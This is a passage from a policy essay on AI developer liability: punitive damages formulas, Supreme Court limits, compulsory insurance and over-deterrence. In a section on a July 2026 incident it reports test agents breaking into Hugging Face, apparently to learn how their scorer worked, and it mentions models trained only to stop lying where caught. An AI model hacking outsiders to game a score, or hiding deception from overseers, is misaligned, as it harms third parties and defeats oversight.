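Extinction risk is much harder to cover with punitive damages. Weil's post considers a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people come to $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. If the chance of a smaller accident were 1%, the award for that accident would have to be $8 trillion to cover the extinction risk. Even a developer worth $1.4 trillion could pay a large enough award only if the chance of the smaller accident were about 6% or more.

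### Suppressing the small accidents

Developers might also learn to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, they could train a system not to lie in situations where people usually catch it, without fixing whatever causes it to lie. Weil, who told AXRP that he worries about this failure, calls it a Goodhart problem, after the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people have a reason to improve it.

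His formula contains a partial answer. Suppose the developer in the example cuts the chance of the small accident from 1% to 0.1%, while the chance of catastrophe stays the same. *CT* falls to $100,000 and the award rises to $100 billion. The developer has a 0.1% chance of paying $100 billion, so its expected punitive damages are still $100 million. It saves only $900,000 in expected compensation. Weil notes that this protection disappears if the developer prevents every payable accident.

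It also disappears once the award is larger than the developer can pay. A developer worth $50 billion with a 0.1% chance of the small accident expects to lose at most $50 million. Making the accident ten times rarer again cuts that to $5 million, although the chance of catastrophe hasn't changed. The jury must also notice that the developer made the small accident rarer but not the catastrophe. If the jury estimated *CT* from the harm actually done, the award would stay at $100 million however rare the accident had become, and suppressing accidents would always lower the developer's expected damages.

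*Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) models products, such as self-driving vehicles, that can cause ordinary accidents and also carry a risk of harm too large for full liability. In the model, companies tend to give such products too much autonomy. Making a company pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can reduce this tendency and leave society better off, even if it also discourages research and development. According to the National University of Singapore's notice of a talk on the model (NUS, 2024), the best level of liability for the AI differs from that for its human user, even when the losses are identical.

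In Chen and Hua's model, a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of both autonomy and research if the research reduces AI's risks generally, but no liability rule is fully efficient if the research aims specifically at the extreme risk. In the version of the paper in *The Economic Journal*, they add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better.

The worked example shows why research aimed at the extreme risk is difficult to encourage. If a court always set punitive damages at 100 times the harm from the small accident, the $30 million of research that halves the chance of catastrophe would save the developer nothing, because it would change neither the size of the award nor the chance of having to pay it. Weil's formula gives the developer a reason to fund the research, because the award falls when *N* falls. His proposal therefore seems to avoid the problem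 in Chen and Hua's model, but only if the jury can tell that the research worked. If it can't, the formula works much like a fixed multiple of the ordinary damages.

Greater liability may also do little if the developer can pass on the cost. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model to other companies, which build products with it. Making the provider liable gives it a direct reason to invest in safety but also indirectly reduces investment, and either effect can be larger. In one case, the provider raises its access fees to cover the liability, and nobody's safety investment changes.

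### Putting a number on the catastrophe

The punitive award is proportional to the estimated chance of a catastrophe, and informed people's estimates differ by much more than a factor of ten. If the jury in the example puts the chance at 1 in a million, the award falls from $10 billion to $1 billion. At 1 in 10,000, it rises to $100 billion.

Such differences could easily change what a developer does. Suppose the true chance is 1 in 100,000, so that the $30 million of research is worth $50 million to society. A developer that expects juries to use the lower estimate would save only $5 million by doing the research, so it wouldn't do it. One that expects them to use the higher estimate would be willing to spend up to $500 million on the research.

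Weil would have the jury decide what a reasonable person, with the information that the developer had or should have had, would have thought about the risk from this particular system before its training or release. This is a narrower question than the overall chance that AI causes human extinction. Weil suggests that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, could examine specific ways in which the system might cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the probability that the system could do it, and then the probability that it would if it could. Multiplying a 1% chance that the system was capable by a 1 in 1,000 chance that a capable system would do it gives the 1 in 100,000 in the example. Adding up the expected harm from several such possibilities gives a minimum for *N*, since the testers will have missed some.

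The smaller accident may be evidence of what the developer should have known, but the jury has to use it carefully. The developer didn't know the accident would happen when it made its decision, so Weil wants the testers to use the accident only to choose which possibilities to examine, not to treat those possibilities as more likely. Jurors may find this separation difficult because of hindsight bias.

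Weil also argues that juries needn't be accurate in every case. They already put figures on pain and suffering after hearing competing experts, and a developer decides how careful to be based on the average award it expects. He is right that random errors matter less than consistent bias, but awards that are too high or too low by the same factor don't cancel out. If juries are equally likely to award $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion when the correct figure is $10 billion, the average award is $37 billion, because the highest award is $90 billion too high and the lowest is only $9 billion too low.

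Even when punitive damages are correct on average, large, rare awards cause problems. Rhee argues in *A financial economic theory of punitive damages* that these outliers, rather than the total amount awarded, are the main problem, because they are unpredictable and can put companies in financial distress. He criticises the standard economic theory for treating punitive damages only as a way to make up for liability that companies escape. Weil's proposal has the same weakness, since it deliberately concentrates liability for a catastrophe on an accident that will probably never happen.

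A fixed formula would make the awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson earlier proposed "foom liability", in which damages rise with the number of danger signs an accident displays from a checklist. ("Foom" is slang for an AI system rapidly improving itself.) Weil finds Hanson's formula fairly arbitrary and doubts that it would remove much discretion, because a system can be partly self-improving. He would welcome a simpler formula whose inputs a jury could estimate reliably, but he doesn't think anyone has one yet.

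Some people conclude that regulation would be better. He replies that regulators must also estimate the risk, and then decide what developers should do about it. This is a fair point about detailed rules, but it applies less to some others. A regulator can sensibly require a cheap safety test across a wide range of risk estimates, but a jury has to choose one number, so a tenfold disagreement about the risk becomes a tenfold disagreement about the award.

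### The Supreme Court's limits

Even if a jury found the right amount of punitive damages, it might not be allowed to award that amount. The US Supreme Court has limited punitive damages under the Constitution's due process clause, which protects people from being arbitrarily deprived of their property.

The plaintiff in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) had discovered that BMW repainted his new car before selling it. A jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, which Alabama's supreme court reduced to $2 million. The US Supreme Court rejected even the lower figure. It told judges to consider how blameworthy the conduct was, how the award compared with the harm, and what civil penalties the law set for similar conduct. *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) involved an insurer that had refused to settle a claim against its customers. The Court overturned an award of $145 million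 in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and wrote that few awards with more than a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional.

In the worked example, the punitive award is 100 times the compensation. If judges cut it to nine times, the developer would pay $900 million in punitive damages. With a 1% chance of the accident, it would expect to pay $9 million for imposing a $100 million risk, so the award would supply only 9% of the incentive Weil wants. If someone had stopped the same system after only $1 million of harm, a ratio of nine would limit the award to $9 million.

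Weil could reply that the Court has also let judges compare the award with the harm likely to result. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a fraudulent scheme that cost the victim $19,000 but could have cost it millions. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) makes this reply much weaker. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think about other smokers. The Court held that a jury may consider the danger to other people when deciding how blameworthy the defendant was, but may not punish the defendant for harming people outside the case. It also explained that the potential harm considered in its earlier decisions was harm to the plaintiff.

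Almost all the harm from a $10 trillion catastrophe would fall on people outside the case. An advocate of the proposal could argue that the award is only a price for the risk and doesn't punish the developer for injuring those people, since the catastrophe never happened. This distinction makes economic sense, but the Court was partly worried that a defendant can't properly answer claims about unidentified victims, and all the victims of a hypothetical catastrophe are unidentified. *Williams* is probably a greater obstacle than the ratio, because it affects the reason for the award and not just its size.

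### What a statute could change

State law's requirement of malice or recklessness is a separate obstacle to punitive damages. Weil compares recklessness to extremely bad negligence. A developer could create a large uninsurable risk without being reckless, and a developer held strictly liable might not even have been negligent.

Weil thinks courts could drop the malice requirement but probably won't. Polinsky and Shavell made their economic case for a different approach to punitive damages decades ago, and courts didn't adopt it. Many lawyers think punitive damages should express disapproval of especially bad conduct, and find it wrong to punish a company that was careful. In *Retributive Damages*, Markel defends punitive damages as a form of retribution, which fits the malice requirement much better than Weil's proposal does.

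A state legislature could remove the requirement by statute, tell juries to count risks that never materialised, write a formula into the law, and announce all of this before the first accident. Sending part of the money to the AI safety fund that Weil proposes would avoid giving the victims of a $100 million accident an extra $10 billion. It wouldn't weaken the incentive, because the developer would pay the same amount whoever received it.

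No statute can override the Constitution, but Weil hopes an explicit one would satisfy much of the Supreme Court's concern about fair warning. In *Gore*, the Court worried that BMW had no notice it might face such a penalty. A legislature could also set a heavy civil penalty for taking uninsurable risks, so that judges reviewing an award would have a similar penalty to compare it with. Neither change would directly address the rule in *Williams* about people outside the case.

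The legislature could try to avoid *Williams* by having the state collect the money as a fine. A fine would no longer be a tort award, though, and the Constitution separately forbids excessive fines. Officials would also have to estimate the same probabilities. A statute could solve the state-law problems and give a developer clear notice, but it couldn't guarantee that the Supreme Court would accept a punitive award large enough for Weil's purpose.

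### The break-in at Hugging Face

A recent incident resembles the accidents Weil has in mind. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, and judged that their main motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked.

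As in Weil's clinical trial example, AI systems pursued a narrow goal in a way nobody had authorised and harmed an outsider without causing a catastrophe. The incident is also some evidence against the worry that dangerous behaviour will never appear early. It is weaker evidence about more capable systems, which might be better at hiding what they do.

Damages for a break-in can cover the cost of investigating it and repairing systems, lost business, and losses to customers whose information the intruder reached. Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff. Its customers would have to prove their own losses, and courts often deny negligence claims for purely financial loss.

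OpenAI would probably not escape liability just because its agents acted on their own. The British law firm Penningtons writes in *AI liability enters the real world*, its commentary on autonomous cyberattacks, that judges are unlikely to accept the defence that "the AI did it". They would look at duty, foreseeability, causation and reasonable care, as in other cases. American courts would probably start with the same issues, so a plaintiff who could show that OpenAI contained its agents carelessly might well recover her losses under existing law.

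Punitive damages under Weil's proposal would be harder to calculate. OpenAI could argue that agents interested in a test's scoring had no reason to do anything catastrophic, so *N* was small. Weil would require the developer to show that it had good grounds for believing this beforehand, and he doubts that developers usually could. The elasticity would depend on how the break-in could best have been prevented. Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. Training the agents not to attack outsiders might have reduced that risk, whereas fixing one gap in the test's isolation might have prevented the same break-in but done little about the danger from models already in public use.

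The constitutional limits could then make the award too small to matter. If the victims proved $20 million of losses and met today's recklessness requirement, a nine-to-one limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would cap punitive damages at $180 million. The total of $200 million would be about 0.014% of the $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment.

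Any lawsuit over the break-in would be in its first months, so no jury would have decided on damages yet. The companies could also settle privately, as most parties to civil suits do, and then no court would rule on whether OpenAI should pay for what its agents might have done.

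## Whether insurers would make AI developers safer

Compulsory insurance is Weil's other proposal for dealing with developers that can't pay for the harm they cause. It would compensate victims, and its advocates also expect it to prevent accidents. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (2024), Weil, Pistillo and colleagues point to car insurers, which advise their customers and charge safe drivers less. An AI insurer could likewise charge developers less if they meet safety standards.

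### How premiums could make a developer careful

Suppose a start-up worth $2 billion sells a model that has a 0.5% chance each year of doing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, and a precaution costing $30 million a year would halve it. Without insurance, the start-up can lose only its $2 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected losses by just $5 million a year, and it doesn't take the precaution.

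Now suppose the law makes the start-up insure the whole $20 billion. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the premium is $100 million a year, or $50 million with the precaution. The start-up could never have paid for the remote loss itself, but it has to pay the premium every year. It therefore takes the precaution, because spending $30 million saves it $50 million.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the start-up has taken the precaution. If the premium is $100 million either way, the precaution saves the start-up nothing. The start-up then has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer would pay for the accident and the start-up would keep its $2 billion. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Insurers try to limit it by inspecting their customers, making them pay part of each loss, or refusing to cover those without particular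 safeguards.

Like the judgment-proof person in Shavell's example, the start-up wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, because the premium is at least five times its own expected loss of $10 million a year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) gives two more reasons to make insurance compulsory. Overconfident founders buy too little of it, and an insurer that helps a customer become safer may lose that customer, who no longer sees a need for cover. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up in the AI insurance business, although the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative funded this research.

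Compulsory insurance also needs liability to make developers safer, because an insurer that never expects to pay a claim has no reason to inspect anyone. The comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) made this point to a state working group that had suggested insurance alone might be enough.

### The objection from cyber insurance

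Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, doubt that insurers could tell careful AI developers from careless ones. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they argue from the history of cyber insurance, which covers losses from data breaches and other attacks on computer systems.

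In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would collect data on attacks, work out which defences succeeded, and give discounts to companies that used them. Insurers also revised their policies every year, while a new regulation could take many years. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little to make computer systems more secure.

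One reason was a shortage of data. The law required companies to report breaches of personal information, but they could keep most other attacks secret, and usually did to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. The data that insurers did have soon went out of date because attackers changed their methods. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives the example of ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's data and demand payment. In 2019 and 2020, insurers received an unexpected surge of ransomware claims, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

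Insurers also had trouble judging how secure a customer was. Most relied on long questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. A technical inspection would catch the mistake, but customers and their brokers disliked intrusive inspections and could go to a competitor. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. As with the flat premium in the example, a company that improved its security still paid about the same.

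Even insurers willing to inspect their customers didn't know exactly what to require. Insurers commonly asked for firewalls, encryption and multi-factor authentication, but had little good evidence about which of these prevented the most harm.

Finally, a single failure could affect a large share of an insurer's customers. Insurers normally protect themselves by covering companies in different places and industries, but companies everywhere use Windows or Amazon's cloud service. Many cyber insurers responded by limiting how much cover they sold and excluding state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure. They also asked the government to share the largest losses.

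Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be at least as bad for AI. Most reporting of AI incidents is voluntary, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that an AI model wrote the malicious code. Experts agree on broad ideas such as audits and testing, but not on which safeguards work. Many businesses also build their products on the same few models, so one fault could harm all of them. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for accidents such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and could become common enough for insurers to model.

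The objection is strongest when applied to the choice of safeguards. In the example, both the insurer and the start-up knew that the precaution would halve the risk. If nobody knows how much a precaution would reduce the risk, the insurer can't sensibly offer a discount for it, and employing more inspectors wouldn't change that.

### How lawyers shield the findings

Insurers can also save money by helping a customer avoid liability after an accident, which does nothing to prevent the next one. After a cyberattack, the insurer often supplies the lawyer who oversees the investigation. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) attributes lawyers' dominant role partly to the belief that they can keep the findings confidential. Woods, Böhme and colleagues interviewed 69 experts for a related study and found that cyber insurance sends work to a small number of firms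 that investigate and contain attacks.

In one class action, a federal court ordered a company to give the plaintiffs its report on how attackers had breached its systems. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) reports that lawyers responded by placing tighter limits on what outside investigators could write down or recommend. These limits make it harder for the company and others to prevent similar attacks. They also worsen the insurer's shortage of data, because its claims records may not show which safeguards the customer had in place.

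The interviewees generally thought that companies still gained far more from reducing the risk of attacks than they lost if their documents were later used against them in court. The secrecy therefore seems to harm learning after an attack more than it weakens companies' desire to prevent one. That is still a serious problem for AI, where so much depends on learning from early accidents. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in within weeks, but a developer whose insurer controlled the investigation might be less willing to allow this.

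### How bad the cyber record is

Trout thinks cyber insurers have done better than their critics suggest. He cites their loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, which insurers usually try to keep between 40% and 60%. The NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion of insured losses in 2017, yet the industry's loss ratio that year was only 32.4%. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, when the sudden move to remote work made companies easier to attack. The ratio has since returned to its earlier level.

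The pandemic can't explain the part of the ransomware surge that Schwarcz and Wolff date to 2019. More importantly, a healthy loss ratio shows that insurers charged enough in total, but they could achieve the same ratio by charging careful and careless companies the same premiums. Trout acknowledges that the figures provide little information about how insurers price individual customers. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that premiums based on revenue may be good enough to keep insurers solvent.

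Trout's better reply is that insurers can require safeguards even if they can't calculate the right discount. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. This seems to be an improvement, though an insurer that relies on a questionnaire may not find out whether the customer has set up the authentication properly. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' safeguards.

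Trout also argues that even crude premiums discourage companies from doing too much of a risky activity. In the example, suppose the start-up earns $60 million a year from selling the model, before paying for precautions or insurance. A flat premium of $100 million would stop it from selling the model. This is the right result, because even with the precaution, the model would cost society $30 million for the precaution and $50 million in expected harm, or $80 million a year. But the flat premium would also stop the sale of a model that earned $90 million, which would be worth selling with the precaution. Crude premiums can therefore shrink a dangerous industry without making any of its products safer.

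### When insurance reduces harm

Trout mainly asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. The studies he reviews suggest that the answer depends on the kind of risk. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution seems at best to have reduced it a little, and sometimes to have made companies pollute more. Insurance against rarer and more serious pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced it. In another study, American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in the hope of a discount became 30% safer.

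He expects insurers to try hardest to reduce risk when they have a few large customers, because each policy then justifies a proper inspection. Specialised insurers tend to do better than general ones, and the best results usually come from *mutuals*, insurers owned by their customers. Competition can discourage insurers from paying for research that makes a customer safer, because a rival can then offer that customer a lower premium without having paid for the research.

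Trout also thinks strict liability suits insurance better than negligence. Because courts look to industry practice when they judge negligence, an insurer that covered every developer could save money by keeping the industry's standards low. It could also save money by hiding evidence that a customer had been careless. Neither tactic would help much under strict liability, so the insurer would have more reason to prevent accidents. Ramakrishnan's argument that negligence gives a judgment-proof developer better incentives therefore matters less if the developer must carry full insurance.

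Some of these conditions already hold for AI. There are only a few leading developers, and they could cause very large accidents. To create the others, Trout would require the leading developers to insure against specified catastrophes for at least $2 billion each. The policies would not be allowed to exclude failures of critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. He admits that insurers have more trouble reducing losses from criminals, who adapt to defences, so they would find a terrorist's use of a model harder to deal with than an accident during testing.

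Trout's plan would also stop a developer from insuring itself through a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Weil would allow self-insurance, but Trout is probably right that this would lose most of the benefit, because the largest companies would insure themselves and no outside insurer would inspect them.

### What insurance can do for a very large developer

The insurance would still be small compared with the companies buying it. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover in total from commercial insurers. When he wrote, OpenAI was worth $300 billion, and he thought a sudden $20 billion liability might bankrupt it if investors fled. At the $1.4 trillion valuation used in the earlier examples, OpenAI would be worth 70 times the maximum cover.

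So compulsory insurance can't make OpenAI answerable for much more harm than it already is. If OpenAI caused $5 trillion of damage, $20 billion of insurance would pay for 0.4% of it. Trout accepts that insurers would do little about the judgment-proof problem for the largest developers. He expects them to help mainly with three other problems: developers are racing for market share, they underfund safety research that would also benefit their rivals, and their founders may be too optimistic about rare disasters.

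These are reasonable arguments for outside scrutiny, but the premium itself would have little influence on developers. Trout reports from conversations with insurers that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover might cost 6–10% of the insured amount each year. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, and a 25% discount for better safeguards would save the developer $50 million. That might pay for some extra testing, but a company worth $1.4 trillion would hardly delay an important release to save that much.

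The insurer would have more influence if it could refuse to cover a developer. If the law required developers to have insurance, a refusal would shut the developer down until it met the insurer's conditions. The insurer would in effect be a private licensing agency, and it would be as uncertain about what to require as a public one.

### What insurers are doing now

Insurers have been slow to take on this role. Many AI losses fall under ordinary policies that don't mention AI, a situation the industry calls "silent AI". For example, a general liability policy might pay if an AI-controlled product injured someone. Trout says that brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all AI losses seen so far, but that these policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

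Insurers are now narrowing ordinary cover too. *End Silent AI*, by the American law firm Fenwick, describes insurers adding AI exclusions ahead of the 2026 renewals, sometimes by quietly changing definitions. As each type of policy covers less, a customer may have a loss that none of its policies covers. *AI Insurance Gap*, a guide by the law firm Honigman, warns that some exclusions apply to any claim "arising out of" AI. If a hospital uses AI in its notes, scans and treatment recommendations, an exclusion that broad could affect many of its claims.

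Several companies are developing insurance specifically for AI. A post by Trout for the Institute for Law & AI lists his own employer, AIUC, alongside Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout and AIUC founders Dattani and Kvist compare AI insurance to the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin promoted in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer buildings. All three have a commercial interest in the comparison.

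Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance also began with small amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They think fears about the insurability of AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. *Worried About AI Risk?* (2026), a trade press article in Risk & Insurance, makes the same comparison but is less optimistic, because insurers took years to decide which policies should cover cyberattacks and are still settling some of those questions.

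Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about ordinary business losses, but growth in insurance for those losses wouldn't necessarily lead insurers to offer billions of dollars in catastrophe cover. Trout expects them to refuse catastrophe cover above about $500 million unless the government intervenes.

### The nuclear precedent

American insurers were similarly unwilling to cover the first nuclear power plants, and utilities were unwilling to build them without insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which made operators carry insurance, directed victims' claims towards them, and promised government help with larger losses. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to share the risk.

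Insurance for nuclear accidents now has two layers. Since 2024, the operator of a large plant has had to carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident does more damage than that, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. Together the layers provide roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide how to help the remaining victims.

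The nuclear insurance pool behaves much as advocates of AI insurance would hope. Trout reports that it employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and charges more for those that do badly. A 1981 study calculated that its premiums implied one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one per 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, showed that the insurers' figure was closer.

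This is impressive, though premiums also include a margin for costs and uncertainty, so the insurers may not have believed that accidents were so likely. It is also evidence about how insurers price risk, not about whether they prevent accidents. The pool's ratings of individual plants agree fairly well with the regulator's reports, but the insurers may be noticing the same faults as the regulator. Nobody can easily tell how safe the plants would have been with the regulator but without insurers.

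In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout used the nuclear example to argue for AI liability that is strict, limited and exclusive. Only the developer would pay for a catastrophe, up to a cap, and it would have to carry insurance. Exclusive liability would let insurers concentrate their money on a few policies instead of also covering every supplier and customer.

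The cap is much harder to justify for AI. A cap matters little to a utility that couldn't have paid more anyway. But in the earlier example of a $5 trillion harm, a $500 million precaution was worth $700 million to OpenAI. With liability capped at $16 billion, the precaution would be worth only $8 million, and OpenAI would decline it. Trout argues that a high enough cap would do little damage, because companies probably stop adding precautions once their liability is large enough. But in this example, the cap would have to exceed $1 trillion to keep the precaution worthwhile, far more than insurers could cover.

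Sharing the cost of accidents may be a more useful idea to copy. Five AI developers could create a $16 billion fund without money from insurers by each promising to pay $3.2 billion after an accident. Each would have a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. But AI developers compete much more directly than most utilities did, and they would be reluctant to let rivals inspect their models.

Trout has suggested that the government charge developers a risk-based premium for losses that private insurers cannot cover. Nobody could make a claim after human extinction, so the premium for that risk would in effect be a tax, and he would spend the money on safety and similar programmes. Even the richest developer would have to pay now for the risk of the worst harms. But officials would have to estimate the probabilities of those harms, which is Weil's objection to taxing AI risk.

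### Which comparison fits AI better

For a handful of very large developers, nuclear insurance is the better guide to how hard an insurer would work to reduce risk. An insurer with $2 billion at stake on each of five customers could afford to send engineers instead of relying on a questionnaire. If it were the only insurer allowed to provide the cover, developers couldn't avoid its inspections by switching to a competitor. This answers a large part of Schwarcz and Wolff's objection, which draws on a market with many customers and competing insurers.

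Cyber insurance is a better guide than nuclear insurance to whether those engineers would know what to require. Developers replace their models within months, whereas a reactor's design changes little over decades. Inspectors would also have nothing comparable to the detailed safety standards that a federal agency sets for reactors. Most of the engineers who understand the models work for the developers. Trout hopes that a mutual could borrow them, but the developers would then own the insurer that inspects them, and they might all prefer undemanding rules.

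Insurers also do badly with dangers they haven't imagined. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. Trout notes that governments didn't foresee the attacks either. Insurers already know that AI catastrophes are a possibility, but they may not recognise the particular failure that leads to one.

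Compulsory insurance therefore looks useful for smaller developers, which could cause far more harm than they could pay for but no more than insurers could cover. For the largest developers, it would mostly be a way of paying for expert inspection, and its value would depend on how quickly the inspectors learned which safeguards work. To learn this, Trout's insurer would need information about accidents and near misses at every developer, as much as any regulator would. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the one for aviation, and Schwarcz and Wolff want the law to require companies to report AI harms.

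## Over-deterrence and lost benefits

Developers that can't pay for the harm they cause will take too little care, but liability can also stop a developer from releasing a model that would do more good than harm. Economists call this second problem *over-deterrence*. It can happen because a strictly liable developer pays for the harm its model does to outsiders but can't charge them for the benefits they receive.

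### Two possible mistakes

Suppose a developer has taken every reasonable precaution with a new model. Releasing it would earn the developer $1 billion, give other people $5 billion of benefits that they don't pay for, and do $2 billion of expected harm to outsiders. Release would therefore be worth a net $4 billion to society. But a strictly liable developer would expect to pay $2 billion in damages and lose $1 billion overall, so it would withhold the model.

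If the outside benefits were only $0.5 billion, release would cost society a net $0.5 billion. The strictly liable developer would again withhold the model, and this time that would be the right decision. Under negligence, however, a developer that the court considers careful would pay nothing for the harm, so it would release the model and keep its $1 billion.

Call the developer's profit *R*, the outside benefits *B* and the expected harm *h*. Society gains from a release when

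*R + B > h*,

but a strictly liable developer releases the model only when *R > h*. As long as it can pay the damages, it never releases a model that does more harm than good. But it withholds every worthwhile model whose profit is smaller than its expected harm. A developer that expects a court to find it careful releases any model that makes a profit.

Either mistake can be the worse one. In these examples, strict liability costs society $4 billion and negligence costs it $0.5 billion, but if the expected harm in the second example were $20 billion, negligence would cost $18.5 billion.

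A negligence court could avoid both mistakes by examining the decision to release the model and counting everyone's benefits. In the first example, it would compare $2 billion of harm with $6 billion of benefits and excuse the developer. In the second, the benefits would be only $1.5 billion, so the court would find the release unreasonable, and a developer that foresaw this would withhold the model.

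This is Ramakrishnan's main reason for preferring negligence. To show that courts can examine such decisions, he cites *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball. One of the judges, Lord Reid, wrote that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Ramakrishnan accepts that social norms excuse the driver who takes the prettier route, but he doesn't think they allow a company to release a model that may behave dangerously.

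Courts won't always look so closely. Judges can hold that a defendant owed no duty of care, which ends the case before a jury hears it. According to the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American tort law, they may consider this when a plaintiff claims that merely making a product was negligent. Ramakrishnan considers such rulings an advantage of negligence because they protect valuable activities from lawsuits. But a no-duty ruling usually covers a whole category of conduct. A ruling meant to protect the developer in the first example could easily also protect the one in the second, whose model is the same except that it benefits fewer people.

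The objection to strict liability also depends on who receives the outside benefits. If they go to the developer's customers, the developer may be able to cover the $1 billion shortfall by raising its prices. Customers who gain $5 billion more than they pay could pay the extra $1 billion, especially if rival developers face the same liability and have to raise their prices too. The developer can't recover the shortfall this way if the benefits go to people who aren't its customers, or if it gives the model's weights away.

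### When customers misuse a model

General-purpose models are especially likely to benefit people who don't pay for them, and customers can misuse them in many ways. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack into a crypto wallet and steals the money. In a second example, a model makes e-mails much easier to send, which helps a criminal spread malware to more computers. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay in both cases, a result Ramakrishnan thinks virtually any court would reject.

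Courts limit the responsibility of other sellers in a similar way. Car dealers, for example, don't have to find out whether their customers have driving licences. Companies that make components that aren't defective are usually not liable when another company builds those components into a defective product. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's supreme court doubted that a manufacturer could insure against the unknown dangers of every product that someone might use with its own.

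A developer can be in a similar position to a component maker. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university obtains a model's weights and carelessly adapts the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. If the developer had to pay as well, it might stop supplying hospitals and universities, even when it had no reason to expect carelessness. The developer of a general-purpose model has to consider its use in medicine, programming, finance and many other fields, while the maker of a narrow medical system can at least study how doctors will use it.

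Strict liability would also affect what a model tells people. A developer has to decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If it must pay whenever somebody uses an answer to harm himself, it may train the model to refuse many questions from people who need the information. Making it pay only when giving the answer was unjustified would bring its interest closer to society's. The same problem arises when a medical chatbot suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong.

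Ramakrishnan considers it indefensible to excuse developers from liability for all misuse, a position he attributes to some people in the industry. He accepts that negligence liability can discourage useful models, because courts make mistakes and even a successful defence is expensive. But he argues that judges can adjust the duty of care to deal with this, whereas strict liability doesn't let them consider a model's benefits.

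Driving a dangerous product from the market can leave the public worse off when most of its benefits go to people who don't pay the owner. This is an exception to the rule an English judge gave in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), that the public is better off without a dangerous machine if its profits can't pay for the damage it does. Ramakrishnan gives the example of vaccines, which fit well because each vaccinated person also protects other people, who pay the manufacturer nothing. Liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market or reduced their production, and Ramakrishnan cites the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom's finding that vaccine research flourished after legislation shielded the manufacturers.

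### Limiting strict liability to dangerous capabilities

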